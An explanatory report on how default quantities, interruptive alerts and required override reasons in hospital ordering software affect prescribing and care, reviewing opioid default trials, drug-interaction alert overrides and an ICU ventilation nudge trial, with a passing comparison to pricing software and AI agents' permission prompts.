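# Defaults and override-reason requirements in clinical decision-support software, and what they predict for pricing software and AI agents

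## What are default orders, alerts and override reasons?

Most hospital clinicians order drugs, tests and treatment through an electronic health record (EHR), the software that also holds patients' records. Clinical decision support is the part of that software that suggests, pre-fills, warns about or blocks orders. It can cover medications, laboratory tests, preventive care and diagnoses, according to *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, an evidence review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). A default is the option that takes effect unless the user changes it, such as a tablet count already filled in on a prescription form. An alert is a message that interrupts an order to warn of a possible problem. An override is a decision to go ahead with the order despite the alert. Many systems then require an override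 reason, an explanation that the software stores with the override.

Other software has similar features. Pricing software recommends a price to a manager, who can override it by rejecting or changing it. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on someone's behalf, may pause for a permission prompt, a request that the user approve one action before it runs. Hospitals have studied such features for much longer, with published work on decision support going back to the 1990s.

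### One prescription

A hypothetical patient taking citalopram, an antidepressant, comes to a clinic with a painful knee, and the doctor decides to prescribe tramadol, an opioid painkiller. The details of what happens next come from two American systems, the order form at Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx and the interaction alerts at Partners HealthCare in Boston.

The order form opens with some fields already filled in, such as the number of tablets to dispense. At Montefiore, that field had typically been set to 30 or left blank, depending on the product. Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues set it to 10 at half of the sites in a trial, reasoning that 10 tablets last most people three to five days (*Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, 2021). The doctor could still type any other number. When the field is blank, the doctor has to enter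 a number, which is called an active choice.

A default involves no message, and accepting it takes no effort. Acceptance is also ambiguous in the data, because a doctor who prescribed the default 10 tablets may have judged 10 to be right or may never have looked at the field.

The software then checks tramadol against the patient's list of current medicines. Taking citalopram and tramadol together raises the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to too much serotonin activity. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) lists this pair among those that triggered alerts at Partners. Alerts there gave the type of interaction, often suggested a course of action (such as avoiding using both drugs) and linked to a longer reference text.

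The doctor can now cancel the order, and perhaps start again with a different painkiller, or override the alert. At Partners, overriding meant picking a coded reason, which is one from a fixed list. The doctor could say that they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose, that the patient had already tolerated the combination, or that no reasonable alternative existed. The last entry was "Other", which called for a typed explanation, or free text.

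The reason "Patient has already tolerated combination" is a claim about the past, which the patient's record may confirm or contradict. "Will monitor as recommended" is a promise, and nobody can know yet whether the doctor will keep it. The Partners software made that easier by offering the relevant follow-up laboratory tests at the same time. The doctor then signs, and the prescription goes to the pharmacy with the quantity, override and reason on file.

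A hospital that collects many such episodes can compute an override rate, the share of alerts that users override. If doctors override 150 of the 200 alerts they see in a week, the rate is 75%. The rate does not measure bad prescribing, because doctors are usually right to override irrelevant alerts. Researchers therefore also count appropriate overrides, which are those that reviewers judge clinically justified after reading the patient's chart.

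### Degrees of friction

The Partners alert was one of several ways to intervene when a doctor places an order. The table lists them from least to most obstructive, using the tramadol prescription as the example.

| Degree | What the doctor meets | What going ahead takes |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | A note about citalopram beside the order | Nothing |
| Soft stop | A message that interrupts the order | A click on the screen |
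| Soft stop with a reason | The same message with a list or a text box | A coded or typed reason |
| Accountable justification | A text box whose contents go into the patient's record | A typed reason that colleagues can read |
| Hard stop | A blocked order | A step outside the screen, such as a phone call |

Accountable justification may take no more typing than an ordinary free-text reason, but it goes in the patient's record, where the next doctor may read and question it. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) point out in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* that the reasons doctors attach to interaction alerts are often invisible to other users.

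The extra step needed to get past a hard stop usually involves a second person. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* describes the typical step as a call to a pharmacist or a medical specialist.

One system can use several degrees at once. Partners sorted drug interactions into three levels of severity. The software displayed information about the mildest without interrupting the doctor. It used the soft stop with a coded reason, described above, for interactions likely to cause serious injury. It allowed no override for life-threatening ones, so the doctor had to discontinue one of the two drugs to proceed. Hospital clinicians in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* also favoured alerts that interrupt more when the problem is more critical.

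Researchers define "hard stop" and "soft stop" differently, which makes studies hard to compare. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* defines a hard stop as any alert that the prescriber must respond to before moving on, and a soft stop as one that the prescriber can close without deciding anything. *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders*, a review of decision support for back and neck problems, uses "soft stop" for an alert that lets an order for a scan through once the doctor gives a reason. A compulsory reason box is therefore a hard stop under the North Carolina paper's definition but a soft stop under the spinal review's. It is also a soft stop under the definitions in the table, because the doctor can get past it without leaving the screen.

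Hospitals can also remove an option without showing any message. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* adds the category "restriction of choice" to an existing classification to cover hospitals that removed a test from the ordering system or from clinicians' lists of preferred orders. A doctor who wants the missing test gets no alert, so there is no override to record.

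### Who sets the options, and why there are so many alerts

Different organizations control different parts of the tramadol screen. The EHR vendor builds the order form and the alert system, which limits the kinds of boxes and reason fields a hospital can have. Another company, such as First DataBank, often supplies the list of drug interactions and rates the severity of each. The hospital decides which severity ratings trigger an interruption, what default number appears in the quantity field and which reasons appear in the menu.

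Partners had unusually strong control over all of this because it had written its own EHR, and its own committee reviewed and approved about 5,000 active interaction rules drawn from commercial databases. The menus of permitted override reasons also vary between organisations. In *Drug-Drug Interaction Override reasons*, a post on a forum for health software specialists, Sittig describes these differences and says that colleagues at two of the organisations asked for the "best set".

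US certification rules require software to let a hospital adjust the severity level of its interaction alerts, but only let named users or system administrators do so. The rules appear in *Drug-drug, drug-allergy interaction checks for CPOE* (2024), a guide from ONC, the federal office that oversees health software. CPOE, or computerized provider order entry, is the ordering part of an EHR. A doctor tired of the citalopram warning generally has to persuade someone else to change it.

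The same rules help to explain the number of alerts. Before a drug order is complete, the software must automatically indicate conflicts with the patient's other medicines and recorded allergies. The rules let the developer choose the form of the warning and do not mention override reasons, so the vendor or the hospital decides whether to make a reason field compulsory. The interaction requirement also looks likely to last. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule from October, removes and revises many certification criteria to reduce burdens on developers, but ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* had not listed the interaction check among the several dozen criteria to be removed or revised.

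A 2009 law, the HITECH Act, paid hospitals and practices to adopt certified EHRs and use them in specified ways, which included keeping interaction and allergy checks switched on. Between 2013 and 2014, the share of non-federal acute-care hospitals with a certified EHR rose from 59% to 97%, according to AHRQ. Few hospitals had their own decision support, so they needed something that would work across many EHRs. The early systems of the 1990s and 2000s had been local projects that their inventors could test and adjust for their own patients. Vendors built most of the replacements and tailored them less to individual hospitals.

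According to *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, the supplier of a general-purpose database rates the generic situation because it lacks the clinical details that decide whether an interaction matters in a given case. Its ratings therefore have to be cautious, and someone who has taken citalopram and tramadol together for a year without trouble may set off the same warning as someone starting both today. Systems also differ in how many severity levels they use and what they call them.

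No one gains much from shortening the list of warnings, either. A supplier that drops a rare interaction risks being blamed if a patient is harmed. If it keeps the warning, clinicians lose a few seconds each time it appears. Ridgely and Greenberg's *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* (2012) complained that the market had not fixed over-inclusive interaction warnings, and that decision support might expose clinicians to more lawsuits without making patients safer. Outside assessments give hospitals another reason to keep warnings on. The Leapfrog Group, an American organisation that surveys hospitals on safety, has them enter test orders for invented patients to test the system's ability to alert prescribers to "frequent serious medication errors" (*CPOE Evaluation Tool Guidance*, 2025). Alerts also tend to stay once they are in place. In *A Tool for Evaluating Medication Alerting Systems*,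 a study of Australian hospitals, one participant said of the local system, "Too many alerts, hard to take out after we put in".

Alert fatigue is a decline in attention to alerts. Clinicians and researchers attribute it to the number of alerts and their low relevance.

### Why the effects can be measured

An ordering system can record each order, each alert, the clinician's response and how long the response took. Researchers can use these records to study ordinary work without watching doctors or asking them to recall what they did. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (2019), for example, set out to measure how long clinicians took to respond to alerts and the total time they spent doing so.

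A hospital can also change a setting in only some clinics or during only some months, and can choose which ones at random. Three study designs are common in this field.

In a cluster randomised trial, researchers randomly assign whole groups, such as clinics or wards, to get the new setting or keep the old one. They compare the two sets of groups over the same period, so a new law or a change in medical practice should affect both alike.

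In a stepped-wedge trial, every group eventually switches to the new setting, in a random order. At each step, researchers can compare the groups that have switched with those still waiting, while adjusting for the general trend over time.

A before-and-after study compares the same place before and after a change. The simplest version has no group that went without the change, so its result also includes the effects of anything else that happened at the same time.

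That last weakness is serious for opioids, because laws and professional habits were changing while hospitals were adjusting their defaults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average prescription falls from 30 tablets to 24 at clinics with a new default, and from 30 to 27 at clinics without one. A before-and-after study of the first group would credit the default with six tablets. Subtracting the fall at the other clinics leaves three:

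(30 − 24) − (30 − 27) = 3

Statisticians call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It assumes that both groups would have followed parallel trends if nobody had changed the setting. Bachhuber and colleagues used this method and checked whether the trends had been parallel before their change. AHRQ excluded before-and-after studies from its review unless they had a comparison group. It also accepted interrupted time series, which take many measurements before and after a change so that any existing trend is visible.

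Bachhuber and colleagues randomised 32 primary care sites and 4 emergency departments rather than individual doctors. They wanted to limit contamination, in which people in the comparison group pick up the new habit, and hoped that colleagues at a site would influence one another. Some contamination could still have occurred, because 26 of the 490 prescribers wrote opioid prescriptions at both intervention and comparison sites after the change.

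Researchers can use patients' charts to check the reasons doctors give for overriding alerts, which they can't do from a log of clicks alone. Slight and colleagues set criteria for checking the reasons in the Partners menu. If a doctor had promised to monitor, the relevant test had to appear in the record within a set time: three days for methotrexate, three weeks for the blood-clotting test that goes with warfarin. If a doctor had written that the patient already tolerated the combination, at least five half-lives of the newer drug had to have passed, a half-life being the time it takes for the amount in the body to fall by half. A pharmacist read the charts, a physician independently reviewed a sample of them, and a third reviewer helped settle disagreements. This method can miss tests done at another hospital, because they may never reach the chart. Researchers can also use records to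 look for harm from a setting that is too strict, as Bachhuber and colleagues did by counting repeat prescriptions, emergency visits and hospital admissions over the following 30 days.

By combining logs, trials and charts, researchers can study how much a pre-filled number changes what doctors order, and whether the patient's care changes too. They can measure how often clinicians override alerts and how often those overrides are wrong. They can also check whether the reasons clinicians are required to give are true, whether having to give one changes the decision, and how much harm a hard stop does when it blocks the right order. Whether the findings also apply to a manager looking at a recommended price, or a user looking at an AI agent's permission prompt, depends on how much they result from conditions specific to hospitals.

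## How far does a default quantity move prescribing?

When a hospital changes the number of tablets pre-filled on an opioid prescription, the average number prescribed usually changes in the same direction, but by much less. In two randomised trials, lowering the default by ten tablets reduced the average by about one or two. The share of prescriptions for exactly the default number can change much more, and at one pair of hospitals it doubled.

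Most of this research concerns opioids because patients often have tablets left over, which can contribute to misuse and overdose. Doctors also have no agreed number of tablets to prescribe. *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (Lord, Walker and colleagues, 2026) reports that prescribers at the same hospital may give different amounts for the same condition.

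### Two randomised trials

Juan Carlos Montoy and colleagues varied the default quantity for opioid prescriptions at two Californian emergency departments and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2020, as *Association of Default Electronic Medical Record Settings...*. The default had been 20 tablets at UCSF Medical Center in San Francisco and 12 at Highland Hospital in Oakland. For 20 weeks the team switched it every four weeks, in random order, among 5, 10, 15 and a blank field, according to *Opioid Prescriptions Affected by Computer Settings* (Fernandez, 2020). They also measured prescribing under the old defaults for eight weeks before and after, NEJM Clinician reported. Nobody told the doctors about the changes or the study.

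The team analysed 4,320 prescriptions from the 104 clinicians. Each extra tablet in the default was associated with 0.19 extra tablets prescribed (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.22). HCPLive's *Altering EHR Settings Reduces Amount of Prescribed Opioids* (2020) reports, as most coverage did not, that the estimate fell to 0.08 (0.04 to 0.12) once the researchers adjusted for other differences between prescriptions.

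One likely reason for the fall is that only the defaults of 5, 10 and 15 (and the blank field) were randomised. The old defaults were 20 at UCSF and 12 at Highland. If UCSF doctors prescribed more tablets for some other reason, such as different patients, the simple estimate of the default's effect would be too high.

A single slope also hides how uneven the response was. Doctors prescribed 1.8 fewer tablets with a default of 5 than with a default of either 10 or 15, so raising the default from 10 to 15 seems to have had almost no effect. In eight of the 15 possible pairs of settings, they prescribed fewer tablets under the lower default. In one pair, they prescribed more with a default of 10 than with a default of 12. That may again reflect a difference between hospitals, since only Highland had used 12.

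The Bronx trial by Bachhuber and colleagues tested a single change for much longer, keeping the default at 10 for 18 months at half of its 36 sites. It covered 21,331 patients, none of whom had received an opioid prescription in the previous six months.

| Measure | Default of 10: before → after | Old settings: before → after | Raw difference in changes | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
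| Prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer | 38.3% → 54.1% | 28.4% → 36.0% | +8.2 points | +7.6 points |
| Mean tablets per prescription | 32.2 → 25.3 | 45.1 → 34.7 | +3.5 tablets | −2.1 tablets |

Of the two rows, the share of small prescriptions is the more trustworthy result, because its raw and adjusted figures nearly agree. For the mean, the raw and adjusted effects have opposite signs. The mean fell by 6.9 tablets at the sites with the new default and by 10.4 at the sites without it, so the raw figures make the default look counterproductive. The drop at the sites with the new default was also smaller in percentage terms, at 21% against 23%. The 2.1-tablet reduction appears only after the statistical model accounts for differences among sites, prescribers and patients.

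That reduction may still be correct, since adjustment is meant to handle groups that differ, and these groups started 13 tablets apart. But the means also depend heavily on a few very large prescriptions. At the sites that got the new default, the mean before the change was 32 tablets and the median was 15. The median then fell to 10, compared with a fall from 15 to 12 at the other sites. The rise in prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer is therefore the more reliable finding. It also lasted, with an effect 2 points larger in months 6 to 18 than in the first six months.

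Over the following 30 days, patients at sites with the new default received 2.7 fewer tablets after adjustment, counting the first prescription and any reorders. The share who needed a reorder did not change significantly (+0.5 percentage points, interval −0.7 to +1.8), and neither did clinic visits, emergency visits or hospital admissions. The total dose also fell, but not significantly. Bachhuber and colleagues suggest that larger reorders may have made up for some of the initial reduction. Their records do not include anything patients obtained outside the Montefiore system.

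Patients on stronger opioids may have fared worse. US law controls schedule II drugs, such as oxycodone, more tightly than schedule III and IV drugs, such as tramadol. Relative to its effect for the weaker schedule III and IV drugs, the new default raised reorders for schedule II drugs by 4.8 points, emergency visits by 1.7 points, and the total dose by the equivalent of about five small oxycodone tablets. Undertreated pain is a plausible cause. The comparison was exploratory and one of several the researchers ran, so it is a reason to test separate defaults for stronger drugs but weak evidence that the 10-tablet default harmed patients.

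### What 0.19 predicts for the Bronx

Suppose a hospital cuts its default from 30 tablets to 10, a reduction of 20. Montoy's two estimates predict these changes in the average prescription:

- Simple estimate: 0.19 × 20 = 3.8 fewer tablets
- Adjusted estimate: 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 fewer tablets

The adjusted Bronx result was 2.1 fewer, with an interval from 0.9 to 3.3. That interval includes the smaller estimate of 1.6 but not the larger one of 3.8, so the smaller estimate generalizes better.

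The match is looser than the arithmetic suggests. Montoy's defaults ranged only from 5 to 20, so a prediction for 30 extrapolates well beyond the data. In the Bronx, 8 of the 44 opioid products on the primary care form had no default before the trial, so the default did not fall by 20 tablets for every product. Half of the patients there were already getting 15 tablets or fewer, so many doctors were evidently choosing their own number instead of accepting 30, and removing a default they ignored should not change much.

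### Larger effects in weaker designs

Most other studies compare one place before and after a change, which can overstate the effect. In the Bronx trial, without the comparison sites, the default of 10 would have appeared to cut prescriptions by 6.9 tablets each, more than three times the adjusted estimate.

Changing the default had one of its larger effects on surgical prescriptions. Chiu and colleagues (2018) studied patients leaving three hospitals after operations, where the default fell from 30 tablets to 12. According to the summary in *Reduction in Hospital System Opioid Prescribing for Acute Pain* (Slovis, 2021), the median prescription fell from 30 tablets to 20 and the mean fell by 5.22 tablets, with no difference in refills. The mean therefore fell by 0.29 tablets for each tablet taken off the default.

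*Pragmatic Emergency Department Intervention Reducing Default Quantity of Opioid Tablets Prescribed* (Johnson, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports on an emergency department at the University of California, San Francisco that cut its default from 20 tablets to 12 in 2021. The average prescription fell from 14.01 tablets to 12.00, or 0.25 tablets for each tablet cut from the default. This ratio and the surgical one are both higher than either of Montoy's estimates. Prescribing was falling across the United States for other reasons, which would inflate both ratios. The surgical result may also be larger because the old default had more influence on prescribers there. The median surgical prescription was exactly the default, while the median in the Bronx was half the usual default of 30.

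The same default can have different effects at different hospitals. When Zivin, White and Chao (2019) introduced a default of 15 pills in two emergency departments, high-dose prescribing fell at only one (*Implementing electronic health record default settings to reduce opioid overprescribing*).

A default far below normal practice leaves most prescriptions well above it. Slovis studied a hospital system in Philadelphia that set the default for every oral opioid to 10 tablets. The hospitals also made doctors enter the length of treatment and gave them a quick button for three days, so the default alone can't explain the results. Across 78,246 prescriptions, the median fell from 54 tablets to 42, still about four times the default. Smaller prescriptions fell most in proportion. The lower quartile (a quarter of prescriptions are this size or smaller) dropped from 40 tablets to 18, while the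 upper quartile dropped from 120 to 90. The median for morphine stayed at 60 tablets.

The average can also hide what a default does. Two emergency departments at the University of Pennsylvania got a new record system in 2015. The old one had made doctors type a quantity, and the new one offered 10 tablets. Delgado, Shofer and colleagues (2018), in *Association Between Electronic Medical Record Implementation of Default Opioid Prescription Quantities*, compared 3,264 prescriptions from before and after the switch:

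| Tablets prescribed | Blank field | Default of 10 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 20.4% | 15.4% | −5.0 points |
| 10 | 20.6% | 43.3% | +22.7 points |
| 11 to 19 | 33.5% | 20.1% | −13.4 points |
| 20 | 22.8% | 16.1% | −6.7 points |
| More than 20 | 2.8% | 5.1% | +2.3 points |

Twice as many prescriptions were for exactly 10 tablets, but the average number of tablets did not change. Doctors in these departments had already been prescribing around 11 or 12, so there was little to cut. Some of the prescriptions that moved to 10 had been for fewer, and the rise at the top of the range also helped offset the reductions.

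### Removing the default

A hospital that thinks its default is too high can require an active choice instead of setting a lower number.

An emergency department in Wisconsin removed a default of 20 tablets in January 2014 without announcing it. The median prescription fell from 20 tablets to 15, and the share of prescriptions for exactly 20 fell from 50% to 23%, according to Santistevan, Sharp and colleagues (2018), in *By Default*. Quantities also varied more. Santistevan and colleagues think this may reflect better care, with fewer tablets for minor pain and more for severe pain, but they had no data on pain to check this. They also suggest that each doctor may have replaced the hospital's default with a personal one and used it for every patient.

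Lord and colleagues (2026) found something similar at a trauma centre in Memphis, using data from November 2017 to June 2018. After the hospital removed a default of 20 tablets, the average prescription fell from 18.16 tablets to 15.35. Emergency physicians, emergency residents (trainees) and senior surgeons cut their prescriptions by about five tablets, and nurse practitioners and physician assistants in emergency medicine cut theirs by about six. Surgical residents, and nurse practitioners and physician assistants in surgery, hardly changed theirs.

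Other hospitals saw little change when they removed a default. Zwank and colleagues (2017) removed a default of 15 tablets in an emergency department, expecting smaller prescriptions, but the mean rose from 15.31 tablets to 15.77. *EMR quantity autopopulation removal on hospital discharge prescribing patterns* (Villwock, Villwock and colleagues, 2019) also studied the removal of pre-filled quantities. Lord and colleagues judge that both studies showed minimal impact. They attribute this to a default of 15 being lower to begin with and to national guidelines having already made doctors more careful.

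Zwank's averages fit that account. Doctors who typed their own number chose almost 16 tablets on average, so the default of 15 had had little effect on how much they prescribed. In Wisconsin and Memphis, the default of 20 was well above what many doctors chose when they had to enter a number themselves.

| Study | Change in default | Typical prescription | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montoy and colleagues | Varied among 5, 10, 15 and blank | 0.08 to 0.19 tablets per tablet of default | Randomised periods |
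| Bachhuber and colleagues | Mostly 30 or blank → 10 | 2.1 fewer tablets, adjusted | Randomised sites |
| Chiu and colleagues | 30 → 12 | Mean down 5.22 | Before and after |
| Johnson and colleagues | 20 → 12 | Mean 14.01 → 12.00 | Before and after |
| Delgado and colleagues | Blank → 10 | Mean unchanged | Before and after |
| Santistevan and colleagues | 20 → blank | Median 20 → 15 | Before and after |
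| Lord and colleagues | 20 → blank | Mean 18.16 → 15.35 | Before and after |
| Zwank and colleagues | 15 → blank | Mean 15.31 → 15.77 | Before and after |

A blank quantity field therefore does not reliably reduce prescribing, because doctors fall back on their usual quantities, which may be higher or lower than the old default.

### Quantities and yes-or-no choices

The best-known medical default appears to have had a much larger effect than any of these. The University of Pennsylvania's health system changed its prescription screen so that pharmacies supplied the generic version of a drug unless the doctor ticked a box marked "dispense as written". Patel and colleagues (2016) reported that the generic share of prescriptions rose from 75.3% to 98.4% (*Generic Medication Prescription Rates After Health System–Wide Redesign...*).

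The share of prescriptions written for generics rose by 23.1 points under the generic default. In the same university's emergency departments, the share of opioid prescriptions for exactly 10 tablets rose by 22.7 points under the 10-tablet default. The two defaults moved nearly the same share of orders by this measure, but their consequences differed. Every order that moves from brand to generic counts fully towards the goal, while a prescription that moves from 12 tablets to 10 removes only two tablets, and one that moves from 8 to 10 adds two.

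The generic default changed a far larger share of the orders it could have changed. Before it was introduced, 24.7% of prescriptions were for brands, and almost all of those switched to generics. Before the opioid default, 79.4% of prescriptions were for a number of tablets other than 10, and a little over a quarter of those switched to 10. Doctors seldom have a reason to insist on a brand when an equivalent exists, but they often have a reason to think that a patient with a broken ankle needs more than 10 tablets or that someone with a mild sprain needs fewer.

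Both Pennsylvania studies were before-and-after comparisons, but a background trend is unlikely to explain a jump to 98%. A default should therefore have its largest effect when there are two options and the user hardly cares which. It will move the average less when the user is choosing an amount and has a view about it.

### Why doctors accept the default

Researchers usually offer some mix of three explanations for why defaults affect prescribing. A default saves effort, because keeping it takes no typing and no thought. It may also look like a recommendation, so a doctor who sees 10 assumes the hospital considers 10 normal. Or it may act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. A doctor who would have typed 20 into a blank field might see 10 and type 15.

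These accounts make different predictions about doctors who change the default quantity. If the default only saves effort, those doctors should enter the same number they would have typed into a blank field. Prescriptions should then cluster at the default, and the rest should keep their old pattern. If doctors anchor on the default, the numbers they type should also move towards it.

The Pennsylvania figures allow a rough test of whether the default works by saving effort. Among prescriptions for any quantity other than 10 tablets, the share for fewer than 10 was 26% before the default and 27% after, and the share for exactly 20 was 29% before and 28% after. The share for 11 to 19 tablets fell from 42% to 35%, and the share above 20 rose from about 4% to 9%. The quantities prescribers typed show no general drift towards 10, which favours the saved-effort explanation.

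The test can't rule out anchoring. The groups are so wide that a doctor's change from 18 tablets to 14 would not show up. The doctors who still typed a number after the default changed may also have had patients with unusual needs.

Effort explains the odd rise in prescriptions above 20 fairly well. A doctor in the new system who wanted something other than the listed options could click "Database Lookup", which brought up a second default of 28 tablets. Half of the prescriptions above 20 were for exactly 28, as doctors who had left the first default accepted the second.

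In Montoy's study, defaults of 10 and 15 produced much the same prescriptions. This fits poorly with a simple version of anchoring, in which the average quantity prescribed rises steadily with the default. The estimates are imprecise, though, so a small difference could easily have been missed.

There is less evidence on whether defaults work by implying a recommendation. Montoy's team kept changing the default settings and never told the doctors about them, so a default can work without anyone endorsing it, though a doctor might still have taken the number for advice. Johnson and colleagues announced their cut to the default quantity in emails and staff meetings. The average quantity prescribed still fell, so knowing about a default does not seem to cancel its effect. Nobody made the same cut in that department without announcing it, so it is unclear whether the announcement helped.

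Nurse practitioners and physician assistants responded more than physicians to Johnson's change. Physicians had been prescribing 12.17 tablets on average, already close to the new default of 12, while nurse practitioners had been prescribing 16.49 and had more room to reduce. The larger response is therefore not clear evidence of greater deference to the hospital's number.

The surgical residents in Memphis prescribed as many tablets as before once the field was blank. Saved effort can't explain this, because typing 20 took as much effort as typing 12. Lord and colleagues suspect that the old default had taught the residents what a normal prescription was, and point out that senior surgeons, who would have treated similar patients, cut their prescriptions by five tablets. Chiu has a related view, and told George (2020), in *Opioid Rx Drop When Default EMR Settings Change*, that lower defaults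 can "reset a prescriber's mindset". But the residents may have seen patients who needed 20 tablets, and the hospital's feedback to staff differed by role.

On balance, saved effort is the best-supported explanation, and these studies can't separate an implied recommendation from an anchor. A trial could test this more directly by printing "usual amount: 10" beside a blank field. Doctors would still see a recommendation and a possible anchor, but they would have to type a quantity whatever they chose. If the effect disappeared, saved effort would be the main cause. The cause matters because a hospital that relies on saved effort needs to keep the number in the field, while one that relies on teaching a norm might eventually be able to remove it.

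### Defaults that raise prescribing

Any of these mechanisms can also increase prescribing. When the default was 20 tablets, half of the opioid prescriptions in the Wisconsin department were for exactly 20. Once doctors had to choose a quantity, that share fell to less than a quarter. Presumably, many patients had been getting more tablets than their doctor would have chosen without a default.

Even a low default can make small prescriptions larger. At the University of Pennsylvania, prescriptions for fewer than 10 tablets became less common when 10 became the default. Delgado and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to set the default at the lowest quantity their doctors already prescribe. This protects the patients who need the least but risks leaving others with too little. The reorders for stronger opioids in the Bronx are a reason to take that risk seriously. Santistevan and colleagues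 doubt that any single number suits all painful conditions.

Many hospitals have set high default quantities for opioids. For *Variability in emergency department electronic medical record default opioid quantities* (2019), Blutinger, Shofer and colleagues surveyed a panel of American emergency physicians and got replies about 299 departments, a third of those they approached. Of these, 161 had a default for common opioids. The median was 15 tablets, compared with about 12 in a typical three-day supply. Fifteen departments had defaults of 30 or more, and the highest was 90.

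The survey counted 93 emergency departments with a default above 12 tablets, which is 58% of those with a default and 31% of all those surveyed. The survey's text gives 42% as the share of defaults above 12 tablets, and Johnson and colleagues repeat that figure as a share of all emergency departments nationwide. The counts don't support either claim, because 42% is the share of defaults at 12 tablets or fewer.

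## Does changing the order change the care?

An opioid order is nearly the same as the care, because a pharmacy dispenses the number of tablets prescribed. Even so, smaller prescriptions in the Bronx did not significantly change emergency visits or hospital admissions over the next 30 days.

Many hospital orders depend on other people to carry them out. A doctor orders a ventilator setting, a respiratory therapist sets the machine, and staff adjust it over the following days. A default can therefore change what doctors order without changing the care patients receive. Even when the care does change, patients may not fare any better. In a trial of ventilator settings, neither a default nor a requirement to give a reason clearly changed what patients received. In a trial of palliative care, a default nearly tripled the share of patients who saw a specialist, but patients did not leave hospital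 any sooner.

### A default and a compulsory reason in intensive care

Tidal volume is the amount of air a ventilator gives per breath. Doctors scale it to predicted body weight, which they estimate from height and sex, because large breaths can injure the lungs. The main evidence for smaller breaths comes from patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of respiratory failure. In the original trial, 31% of patients given low volumes died, compared with 40% of those given traditional volumes, according to Wiki Journal Club. *Implementing nudges to promote utilization of low tidal volume ventilation (INPUT)* (Kerlin, Small and colleagues, 2021) reports that fifteen years later, more than a third of ARDS patients were still not getting low volumes.

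That paper is the protocol for INPUT, a trial in 12 intensive care units (ICUs) at five University of Pennsylvania hospitals. The team tested three changes to the record system:

- **Default order.** The order form filled in a volume of 6 ml per kilogram and selected a ventilation mode to go with it. The doctor could change either with one click.
- **Reason for the order.** The form suggested no volume, but a doctor who entered more than 6.5 ml/kg had to type a reason before the order would go through. A message said that the software would save the answer.
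- **Reason in the charting.** Respiratory therapists had to type a reason when they recorded a volume above 6.5 ml/kg. Each therapist saw this prompt once per patient.

For someone with a predicted weight of 70 kg, the default was 420 ml per breath, and any setting above 455 ml required a reason.

The team sorted the ICUs into six pairs with similar patient numbers and similar past use of low volumes. Within each pair, one unit drawn at random got the default and the other got the compulsory reason. The date on which each pair started was also random. PAIR Center's *Implementing Nudges to Promote Utilization of Low Tidal Volume Ventilation (INPUT) Study*, the research team's summary, describes two more units starting every three months and adding the therapists' prompt six months later. That schedule gives the following number of ICUs in each condition:

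| Months | Usual care | Default or reason in the order | Same, plus reason in the charting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 4–6 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 7–9 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 10–12 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 13–15 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 16–18 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 19–21 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 22–24 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 25–27 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Each row of this stepped-wedge schedule allows a comparison between units during the same months, and the analysis also compares each unit with its own past. The same-month comparisons matter because the trial ran from February 2021 to May 2023, when COVID-19 was changing how ICUs used ventilators. No unit remained in usual care from month 19, so any same-month comparison with usual care comes from the first 18 months.

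Kerlin, Harhay and colleagues (2026) report results for 4,412 patients in *Nudging implementation of low tidal volume ventilation*. The main outcome was the share of a patient's first 72 hours on the ventilator spent at a tidal volume of 6.5 ml/kg or less. The adjusted average ranged from 47.1% to 57.8% across the study groups, and none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

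The trial makes a very large effect from the two settings unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible. The gap between the highest and lowest groups was 10.7 points, or nearly eight extra hours of low-volume breathing out of 72. The protocol planned for 8,000 episodes of ventilation, which would have given the trial a nearly 80% chance of detecting a rise of 15 points. The main analysis included little more than half that number, so the trial could easily have missed a rise of 10. Usual care in some units also already included a daily dashboard that prompted doctors to use low volumes for ARDS.

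The order form's default and compulsory reason appeared only when a doctor placed a new ventilation order in the ICU, so they did not reach the many patients who arrive from the emergency department with the ventilator already running. The team expected 10% to 30% of patients to be in this group and planned to leave them out of the main analysis. The ClinicalTrials.Veeva entry *Implementation of Nudges to Promote Utilization of Low Tidal Volume Ventilation (INPUT)* lists 7,342 patients enrolled, though other exclusions may account for part of the difference from 4,412.

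### Where the effect could have stopped

INPUT's main outcome came from the volumes in patients' charts, not the volumes doctors ordered. When a charted volume differed from the default, the outcome doesn't show whether a doctor changed the default or a therapist didn't follow it. A better order form might fix the first problem but would do little about the second.

Charted care is also an imperfect record of delivered care. In *Waveform data capture substantial variation in tidal volume and other respiratory parameters*, Moin, Bennett and colleagues (2026) compared charted volumes with continuous ventilator readings during 59 ICU stays and found an average difference of 69 ml. For a patient with a predicted weight of 70 kg, that is about twice the distance between INPUT's default and its 6.5 ml/kg threshold. If INPUT's charts were equally imprecise, they put some patients on the wrong side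 of the threshold, which would make a real effect harder to detect. When the charting software requires a reason for a high volume, a therapist can also avoid the prompt by recording a lower number instead of turning down the ventilator.

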